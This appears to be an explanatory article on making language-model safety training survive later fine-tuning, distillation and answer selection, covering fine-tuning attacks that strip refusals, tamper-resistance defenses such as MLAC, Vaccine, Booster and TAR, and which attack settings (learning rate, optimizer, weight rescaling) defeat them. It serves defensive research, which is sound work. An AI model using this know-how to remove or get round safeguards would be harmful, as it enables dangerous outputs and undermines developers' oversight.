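# Safety training that anticipates later optimization of the model

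## What happens to a model after safety training

In safety training, a developer trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests and behave acceptably toward users. This usually comes late, after the model has learned language and many facts from a huge body of text, but it is rarely the last thing that happens to the model. Outsiders download the model and train it further, companies train their own models on its answers, and users generate many answers and keep one. The developer also continues to train it, often to improve something that has little to do with safety.

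A "later optimizer" is any process that, after a given stage of safety training, changes a model, trains on its outputs, optimizes against it or selects among its answers. Some researchers try to account for later optimizers when they design safety training, so that its effects will survive them.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by repeatedly picking a token at random according to those probabilities. The numbers inside the function that determine the probabilities are called parameters, or weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them.

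Training adjusts the parameters until the function does better on a set of examples. "Better" has to be a number, and that number is the loss, which measures how badly the model does; lower is better. For a model that is learning to give particular answers, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, use the standard loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

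$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's request, $s_i$ the standing instructions that come with it, $a_i$ the answer the trainer wants, $m$ the number of examples, and $p$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

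Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, while a rate that is too large makes the steps overshoot and can damage abilities the model already had. In their runs on ordinary data, Qi and colleagues followed the official settings for fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2, which are a learning rate of 0.00002 and 128 examples per step. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of examples.

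Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, updating either all its parameters or a small added set. In supervised fine-tuning, the data includes the answers the model should learn to give. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the developer pairs examples of such requests with refusals, and gradient descent makes refusing more probable. If the examples are varied enough, the model also refuses dangerous requests that were not among them.

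Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits behavior that people find easier to judge than to write out. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model then writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a learned scorer that gives each answer a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring answer $a_1$ to answer $a_0$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

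$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the prompt. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred about 88% of the time.

In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained on the earlier model's answers, and its scores are most reliable on text that resembles them. If the human judges prefer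 a refusal to a dangerous answer, refusals score higher and the policy learns to refuse.

Both methods change how probable an answer is, and neither is designed to delete anything. A model that could produce a dangerous answer before safety training may well need only a modest shift in its parameters to produce it again.

### Four later processes

The most direct way to cause such a shift is to fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek and answered politically sensitive questions with official Communist Party positions. Perplexity, an American search company, trained that behavior out. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 user prompts that had set off censored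 replies. On the download page for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, Perplexity reported that in its own tests the 671-billion-parameter model dealt with such topics openly, across more than 1,000 examples, and did as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Few people outside China would call the censorship a safeguard, but fine-tuning can remove a safeguard in the same way.

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers to a large number of prompts, so it needs no access to the other model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax, one of the three, accounted for over 13 million of these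 exchanges, mostly aimed at coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic has a commercial and political stake in the matter, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, placed the accusation within a long-running argument about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. For safety training, what the student model inherits matters more than the legal question. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose the teacher's safeguards. It gives no measurement of this, but a student trained on millions of answers about code gets very few examples of refusals.

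A policy can also train against a reward model that somebody else built. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, in a smaller campaign of about 150,000 exchanges, used Claude as the reward model for its reinforcement learning by giving it grading tasks with a scoring rubric. One mistaken grade does little harm to a person who reads it, but training moves a policy toward whatever earns high scores, including outputs whose flaws the scorer consistently misses. The same thing can happen in the last step of ordinary RLHF, when a company trains a policy against its own reward model.

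Selection changes no parameters. It means sampling many answers from a model and keeping one, such as the one a scorer rates highest (best-of-k) or the one that comes up most often (consensus). In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used consensus while studying how dangerous their open-weight model gpt-oss could become. It did not raise the model's scores on two tests of biological know-how. Some of the comparison models refused to answer one of the biology tests, and the researchers got past the refusals partly by rejection sampling, another form of selection, which means sampling repeatedly and discarding unwanted answers.

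A high refusal rate for single answers can give much less protection against someone who can sample many answers and choose among them. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100 and each answer is sampled independently, the chance that at least one of 100 answers complies is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

### Who does this, and with what access

Some of the people behind these processes are hostile to the safeguard and want it gone. Others are indifferent to it. They want a better coding assistant or a customer-service bot, and may not notice if the safeguard weakens along the way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, similarly distinguishes malicious from accidental tampering. It defines tampering as changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. Whether someone counts as hostile or indifferent depends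 on the behavior in question. Perplexity was hostile to DeepSeek's censorship and, as far as anyone can tell, indifferent to everything else DeepSeek had trained into the model.

The developer may also change a model through further training. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it built from the same base model as the previous version, GLM-5.2. The company said "Scaling post-training is all we did," as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is everything that comes after the initial training on general text. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the extra training was for coding and for work as an agent, and the model also became better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, enough that Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing. Any safety training done for GLM-5.2 would have been fitted to a less capable model. The International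 AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training.

These processes can also happen one after another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, which had evaluated GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested the model might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. If the researchers are right, the American companies' safety training was followed by distillation, then further post-training by Z.ai, and then a public release of the weights.

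Access matters at least as much as motive, because it determines who can still intervene. Someone who holds the weights can train on any data for as long as they can fund it, without the developer seeing. Someone who sees only outputs must keep requesting more, which gives the provider a chance to notice. Anthropic traced the campaigns through account metadata and traffic patterns, but it also found a single reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those Anthropic banned. A policy with access to reward scores can gradually learn the scorer's errors from them.

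Fine-tuning services give customers more access than outputs alone but less than the weights. The customer uploads data, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model without ever holding its parameters. The provider can screen the data, mix in safety examples or test the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such measures on weights that are already public. Any protection in an open-weight model must therefore be there at release, which is the main reason for designing safety training to anticipate later optimization.

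### The ten-example result of 2023

Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training. They fine-tuned two models that had received extensive safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights were public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each model was trained for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 examples of a harmful request followed by a compliant answer. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies graded 5.

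| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on the ten examples cost less than 20 US cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. The developers had used thousands or millions of data points to train the models to refuse. None of the test requests appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had become generally willing to answer harmful requests rather than just memorizing ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training of that period made only fairly shallow changes to a model. That explanation fits the results well, but the experiment measured only outputs, so it can't show where in the parameters the change took place.

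In the same experiments, mixing 100 safety examples in with the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times its rate before fine-tuning. Only the party running the fine-tuning can apply this remedy. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the model less safe, though to a lesser degree. Open-weight models remain vulnerable in 2026. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective attack on each of the 21 they tested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

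### What a designer has to assume

OpenAI accepted results like these when it prepared to release gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company agreed that testing an open-weight model should include a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make to it. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% with little loss of ability. OpenAI still released the model, in part because even the versions trained for biology and hacking performed worse overall than OpenAI's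 o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

The case for release therefore depended on the model not being very dangerous even without its refusals, and that argument gets weaker as open-weight models get more capable. A designer who wants the safeguard itself to hold has to describe the later optimizer in similar detail, including the steps, data, compute and search over settings it is assumed to have, which together make up the attack budget. The budget Wallace and colleagues imagined is at least five million times the 20 cents Qi and colleagues spent, and a defense that holds against the smaller budget may be worthless against the larger one.

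The description must also cover whether the later optimizer is passive or adaptive, meaning whether it changes its method in response to the defense. Screening the data that customers upload, for example, depends on the assumption that harmful training data looks harmful. Qi and colleagues tested that assumption with ten examples that contained nothing toxic. None of the screening tools they tried flagged any of the ten, yet training on them raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%. Screening could work as designed and still fail to protect the model, because its designers had assumed a different kind of attack. Any method that trains a model with a later process in mind can be tested the same way, by asking what its designer must assume about that process and what follows if the assumption is wrong.

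## How a later training run is written into the training objective

In ordinary safety training, the loss depends on the model the developer has in hand. To prepare for later optimization, the developer has to make the loss depend on the model somebody else will end up with. Let $\theta$ be the parameters at release and $A$ the later process, so that $A(\theta)$ is the model after that process has run. The developer then tries to solve

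$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{Harm}\big(A(\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\text{Cost}(\theta)$$

Harm might be the share of dangerous requests that the changed model answers. Cost is the ordinary ability that the released model loses because of the defense, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that loss counts. Without the Cost term, the problem is trivial. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting the weights with noise gives strong tamper resistance but makes the model useless. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a method named PATCHER, sets a minimum level of usefulness for the same purpose, instead of a penalty.

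The objective is nested because $A$ is usually an optimization too. The developer simulates a training run that starts from a candidate $\theta$, evaluates the result and adjusts $\theta$. The simulated run is the inner loop, and the safety training around it is the outer loop. A count of answered requests has no useful gradient, so the outer loop uses a substitute, such as the model's loss on refusals after the simulated run.

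### A game in which the developer moves first

The developer has to guess $A$, and the order of events makes guessing hard. The developer fixes $\theta$ at release, whereas the later trainer can study $\theta$ before deciding what to do. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits first, and a follower responds after seeing the commitment. In slightly changed notation, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write the solution as

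$$a^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{a}\, u_F(\theta,a), \qquad \theta^* \in \arg\max_{\theta}\, u_L\big(\theta, a^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $u_F$ and $u_L$ are the payoffs of the follower and the leader. The follower's best response is nested in the leader's problem, just as $A(\theta)$ is nested in Harm.

*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) illustrates such games with a defender who spreads limited protection over several targets. Suppose two warehouses are worth 10 and 6 to a thief, and a guard's full attention lowers the value of either by 10. If the guard watches only the first, the thief robs the second and gets 6. The guard does best to split the time 70 to 30, which lowers both values to 3. Past burglaries at the first warehouse would not justify watching only that one, because the thief can switch to the second.

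The thief is now indifferent between the two warehouses, so the theory needs a rule for ties. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* uses the optimistic rule, which breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), which models an adversary trying to get data past a trained classifier, uses the pessimistic rule, which breaks ties against the leader. The pessimistic rule seems safer here, even when the later trainer means no harm. A company may have two fine-tuning recipes that produce equally good coding assistants, one of which weakens the model's refusals, and have no reason to choose the other.

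A hostile follower wants more than compliance. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which defends released weights against edits that cut out a model's tendency to refuse, gives the attacker this payoff (with one symbol changed):

$$u(\theta,a) = \text{ASR}(\theta,a) - \kappa\,[\tau - U(\theta,a)]_+ - c(a)$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model carries out. $U$ is the model's remaining usefulness, and $\tau$ is the minimum usefulness the attacker will accept. The bracket is the amount by which $U$ falls below $\tau$, or zero if it doesn't. $\kappa$ is the weight on that shortfall, and $c(a)$ measures the resources the attack requires. A defense can therefore work by keeping compliance low, by making the model lose its usefulness if it becomes compliant, or by making the attack require more resources.

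Most practical methods simplify the game by replacing the follower's choice with one or a few fixed training runs. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, averages the harm over a set of simulated attacks. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) states the problem more strictly, with an adversary that searches a set of procedures for the one that works best. The size of the set roughly represents the adversary's budget. The difference matters because an attacker needs only one procedure that works, and a defense that does well on average can still fail badly against a particular procedure.

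### Small perturbations and whole training runs

The nested objective resembles an older technique, adversarial training, which prepares a model for the worst small disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta+\delta)$$

The disturbance $\delta$ was originally a change to the input, such as a faint pattern over a photograph. For fine-tuning defenses it becomes a change to the weights or internal activations, and $S$ limits its size. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses by their loss functions. Six protect a bounded region of this kind, and another six simulate a future attack at least in part. The other three use no simulated attack and either scramble the model's representations of harmful requests or tie learning harmful behavior to a loss of ability.

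A model with a single parameter shows why a bounded region may not be enough. Let the harmful loss be $\frac{h}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, so the most harmful setting is 1, and let the released model sit at 0. The number $h$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is $h(\theta-1)$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by $1-\eta h$, and after $T$ steps the distance is

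$$(1-\eta h)^T$$

With curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.349 after 10 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. If the developer had made the model safe against every perturbation of size up to 0.1, the first step would reach the edge of the protected region and the second would leave it.

Within its region, the older technique has the advantage of covering every direction, including those that no simulated run takes. But it treats the perturbation as external. In the nested objective, the displacement $A(\theta)-\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the developer can try to influence both where later training moves the parameters and how the model behaves there.

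### Differentiating through a simulated run

To use gradient descent in the outer loop, the developer needs to know how a small change in the released parameters would affect the loss at the end of the inner loop. Let $\theta_0=\theta$ be the start of a simulated run of $T$ steps and $\theta_T$ its end. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{out}}(\theta_T) = (I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\;\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta_T)$$

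The last factor is the ordinary gradient at the end of the run. Multiplying by each bracketed factor takes that gradient back one step, until it reaches the start. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. $H_t$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step $t$, the matrix of second derivatives that shows how each entry of the gradient changes when any parameter changes.

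The full table of second derivatives is never written out, because it would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) describe the calculation as a gradient through a gradient, which standard software can compute with an extra backward pass. Their method, MAML, was designed for the opposite purpose, to find starting parameters from which a model learns new tasks quickly. A developer who wants to block harmful learning can use the same calculation with a different outer loss.

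Memory is the harder problem because the calculation works backward through the run and needs the model's state at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the most direct approach would take terabytes even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each step takes less, but one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes, so saving a thousand steps would take 16 terabytes. The outer loop would need a new set of copies for each of its updates.

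Engstrom and colleagues reduce the storage by saving a few states and rerunning training to recover the rest. Their algorithm, REPLAY, needs roughly 30 saved states at a time for a run of 1,000 steps, but it does the training about four times over. They also found that exact gradients through standard training routines are often infinite and generally unhelpful, because the final result changes too erratically with the starting conditions. They therefore redesign the training routine so that the result changes more smoothly. This requires control over the training, which a developer doesn't have when a stranger fine-tunes the model.

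The usual solution is a first-order approximation, which replaces every bracket with $I$. The developer simulates the run, takes the ordinary gradient at its end and applies it directly to the released parameters. This gradient reflects what is wrong with the final model but ignores how that model depends on the released parameters. Finn and colleagues found that the approximation made MAML about 33% faster with nearly the same results. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows when the resulting error does not harm convergence.

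Those results come from methods designed for quick learning, and the shortcut is less accurate for long harmful runs. In the one-parameter example, the exact calculation multiplies the final gradient by $0.9^{10}$, or 0.349, after 10 steps. The shortcut multiplies it by 1, so it overstates the developer's influence by a factor of about 2.9. After 100 steps the factor is about 37,600, because by then the run ends in almost the same place wherever it began. With one parameter, the shortcut gets only the size of the gradient wrong, but with many it also gets the direction wrong, because it leaves out the bracketed terms, which shrink the gradient strongly in steep directions and barely at all in flat ones. It therefore gives too much weight to changes that later training will undo.

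*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* gives a bound on this error relative to the size of the true gradient. For small learning rates it is roughly

$$\eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

$T_{\text{test}}$ is the number of steps the real attacker takes, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the number the developer simulates. The bound assumes that $T_{\text{train}}$ is no larger than $T_{\text{test}}$. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and the safe loss, respectively, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe one. The argument for simulating a longer run is that it shrinks the second part. The first part comes from the dropped brackets and remains even when the two runs are equally long. In the one-parameter example, the first part reaches 10, or 1,000%, at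 100 steps, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

Simulating a long training run takes a lot of compute, so designers may simulate a short one instead, but this can lead to learning rates that are too low. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, used gradients through training to choose learning rates, and got rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude even when they looked 100 steps ahead. The training procedure in *Self-Destructing Models* lets the simulated attacker learn its own learning rate over a few inner steps. If the same bias applies there, the simulated attacker uses a lower rate than a real attacker would find by trying several over a full run.

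### A defense fitted to one run

Suppose the developer of the one-parameter model can set the curvature anywhere from 0.01 to 1 without making the model less useful, and expects a later training run of 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The best choice is 0.01, because the lowest curvature leaves the model farthest from the harmful setting after those 10 steps.

| Curvature | Learning rate | Distance left after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
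|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.00003 |

The defense looks excellent against the expected run, but a later trainer who raises the learning rate to 10 gets exactly the results of the undefended model, because only the product $\eta h$ matters. At a rate of 100, a single step reaches the harmful setting. If the later trainer can choose the learning rate, no curvature above zero gives any protection.

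The developer could easily miss in testing that a learning rate of 10 breaks the defense. On the undefended model, that rate multiplies the distance by $-9$ at every step, so the run diverges. A developer who used the undefended model to choose which learning rates to test would have ruled it out.

Real networks have many curvatures at once, and no single learning rate suits them all, so a developer may be able to do better than this. Still, something similar happens in practice. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four defenses, mostly on image generators and image classifiers. They changed one part of the expected attack at a time: the data, the training strategy (for example, a learning rate ten times higher) or the starting weights. Protection fell substantially, and in many cases the defended model relearned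 the blocked ability nearly as well as an undefended one.

### What the designer has to specify

A claim that a defense works is incomplete until it says which $A$ it works against. Eight things need stating.

- The goal, meaning what the later trainer is optimizing. It may be harmful compliance or something unrelated to the safeguard.
- The data, including how much there is and how closely it resembles the developer's own. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) assumes that the defender does not have the attacker's examples, and so requires protection to carry over to new ones.
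- The number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 as an example of a reasonable limit. Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and let it run for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and in all 72 runs on defended models the model ended up more harmful than at release.
- The learning rate and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into steps. When the PATCHER researchers changed only the optimizer, the overall attack success rate against their own defense ranged from 4.0% with one called Muon to 44.9% with another called RMSProp.
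- Which parameters change. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyzes an attacker who trains a new final layer and leaves the rest of the model alone. Its analysis does not cover someone who trains everything.
- Access, which may be to the weights, a fine-tuning service, reward scores or only outputs. Anyone with the weights can also alter them before training starts. Li and colleagues rescaled a released image generator so that it computed exactly the same function but responded differently to training.
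- Knowledge of the defense, and whether the later optimizer is passive or adaptive.
- What counts as success. An attacker may need a model that is both harmful and useful, or one that beats training from scratch. The developer may in turn want harmless fine-tuning to keep working, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats as desirable but optional.

The search over settings is part of the attack budget and is easy to overlook. A budget of 1,000 steps could mean one run of 1,000 steps or the best of ten runs of 100 steps each. In the one-parameter example, the ten shorter runs are far more dangerous if they use different learning rates.

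### The lesson of 2018

Researchers had already learned from work on adversarial examples that a defense can fail if it assumes a passive opponent. Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Attackers find the alterations by following the classifier's gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the gradient missing, random or useless, in some cases without their designers intending it.

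The defenses had blocked the usual way of finding their weaknesses without removing the weaknesses themselves. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that estimated a usable gradient by other means. Using only the kinds of attack each defense claimed to resist, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Their attack cut one defense's reported accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. The flattened loss in the one-parameter example fails in much the same way, because a larger step size can make up for the small gradient.

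Adversarial training against a strong simulated attack was one of the two defenses that held up, with 47% accuracy on altered images. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others. Simulating the opponent can therefore work, but mainly against the kinds of attack the designer simulates.

They also define an adaptive attack in a way that fits the Stackelberg game. The attacker designs it after the defense is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defense, and is bound only by the stated threat model. One of their warning signs also applies to fine-tuning. An attack that may alter an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, it is probably badly tuned. Similarly, a network that can learn a behavior from scratch should be able to relearn it with enough training, so a simulated attacker that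 never gets it to do so is suspect.

The two fields disagree about whether a defense should rely on the attacker having a limited budget. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and say that a defense which makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has added no robustness. *Self-Destructing Models*, however, aims to make harmful fine-tuning take so many resources that the attacker would rather train a model from scratch. This is a reasonable aim for large models, because training one from scratch can cost many millions of dollars, which few people can afford. But the defense has to keep adding work whatever training settings the attacker chooses. In the one-parameter example, it raises the number of steps needed to get within 0.349 of the harmful setting from 10 to about 1,050, but changing the learning rate brings the number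 back to 10.

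## Training against a simulated fine-tuning run

*Self-Destructing Models* tried the nested objective on a very small scale, using meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) to train the language model BERT-tiny on short professional biographies. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become hard to retrain to identify the person's gender, which stood in for a harmful use. The paper replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model could learn the gender task from ten examples.

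MLAC's inner loop fine-tunes the whole model on the gender task for $K$ steps. The outer loop lowers the loss on the profession task and raises the gender loss all along the simulated run:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{profession}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{gender}}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model after $k$ simulated steps. The simulated attacker has its own output layer and learning rate, and the outer loop tunes both to help the attacker. With only two labels, the model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then get the right answer by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore adjusts the attacker's outputs to help the attacker as much as possible before measuring the loss.

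The attacker in the final test could train for up to 1,000 steps and had 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and set of layers to freeze. After MLAC training with 16 simulated steps, the attacked model did about as well on the gender task as a randomly initialized model given the same data. With $K=0$, which raises the harmful loss without simulating any fine-tuning, the defense had no visible effect. This is good evidence that the simulated run matters, but the experiment covered only one classification task and an attacker with little data. It did not show how much computing an attacker with plenty of data would need.

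### A single simulated step

Running 16 steps of fine-tuning for every update takes a lot of computation when a model has billions of parameters. Two defenses from 2024, Vaccine and Booster, use only one step. Both are for companies that run a fine-tuning service and want their models' refusals to survive training on whatever data customers upload.

Both also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. At rank 8, the addition to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

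Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, start from an observation about hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. When they fine-tuned a model on partly harmful data, the embeddings it computed for its old refusal examples drifted, and the drift grew with the share of harmful data. They concluded that the model should learn to refuse even when something disturbs its embeddings:

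$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\; L_{\text{refuse}}(w,\epsilon)$$

Vaccine adds the disturbance $\epsilon$ to the embeddings and limits its total size to $\rho$. A first pass through the model finds the direction in which the refusal loss rises fastest and sets $\epsilon$ to length $\rho$ in that direction. A second pass trains the model to refuse despite this disturbance. Vaccine therefore needs no harmful answers, but it also doesn't simulate what the later trainer does. It accounts for the number of steps, the learning rate and the data only through $\rho$, which is a guess.

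The gains from this training were modest. Huang, Hu and Liu fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment-classification task. A moderation model then judged 48.2% of its answers to new harmful instructions unsafe, compared with 55.2% for a model that had first received plain safety fine-tuning instead. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%.

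Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, do use harmful answers. Let $f$ be the loss on refusals and $h$ the loss on harmful answers. Booster solves

$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss. Dividing the gradient by its length fixes the step length at $\alpha$. Booster uses the first-order approximation, which loses little accuracy over one short step. Each update takes three passes through the model.

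For a small $\alpha$, the bracket is approximately $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, so Booster in effect trains the model to have a small harmful gradient. Consistent with this, a Booster model's harmful loss started relatively low and fell slowly, whereas a plainly trained model's started high and fell fast. This is close to the flattened loss in the one-parameter example, where a higher learning rate made up for the small gradient. That weakness may not matter much in a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any rate.

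Huang and colleagues tested Booster against LoRA fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, on mixtures like those in the Vaccine tests. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, 8.3% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 33.7% for plain safety fine-tuning and 28.3% for Vaccine. With 2,500 examples, the share rose to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for plain safety fine-tuning. The method was sensitive to its settings. The 8.3% result used a simulated step of length 0.1, while a length of 0.5 gave 72.4%, far worse than with no simulation. Fifty harmful examples were enough to train the defense, but 20 left 54.0% of answers unsafe. The defense and the attacker used different harmful examples from the same collection.

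### TAR's algorithm

Tamirisa and colleagues returned to longer simulated fine-tuning runs in TAR, which they applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They credit the BERT experiment as their inspiration. They use TAR to protect safeguards that block knowledge useful for making weapons and safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests.

Training begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For weapons knowledge, the researchers train the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text line up with fixed random vectors, which scrambles the information. They then repeat the following steps, 750 times for weapons knowledge.

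1. Draw a batch of hazardous text, $x_{\text{TR}}$, for judging all the attacks in this round.
2. Draw an attack from a set of simulated attackers and run it on a copy of the current model $\theta$.
3. Compute the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked model on $x_{\text{TR}}$, and take the gradient at the attacked parameters.
4. Do the same for the other attacks in the round and average the gradients to get $g_{\text{TR}}$.
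5. Draw a batch of ordinary text and compute the gradient of the retain loss, $g_{\text{retain}}$, on the model that has not been attacked.
6. Discard the attacked copies and update the original:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Step 6 uses the first-order shortcut. To save time, TAR runs one attack of 64 steps and treats the intermediate models, for example every fourth one, as the results of shorter attacks.

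The retain loss has two parts:

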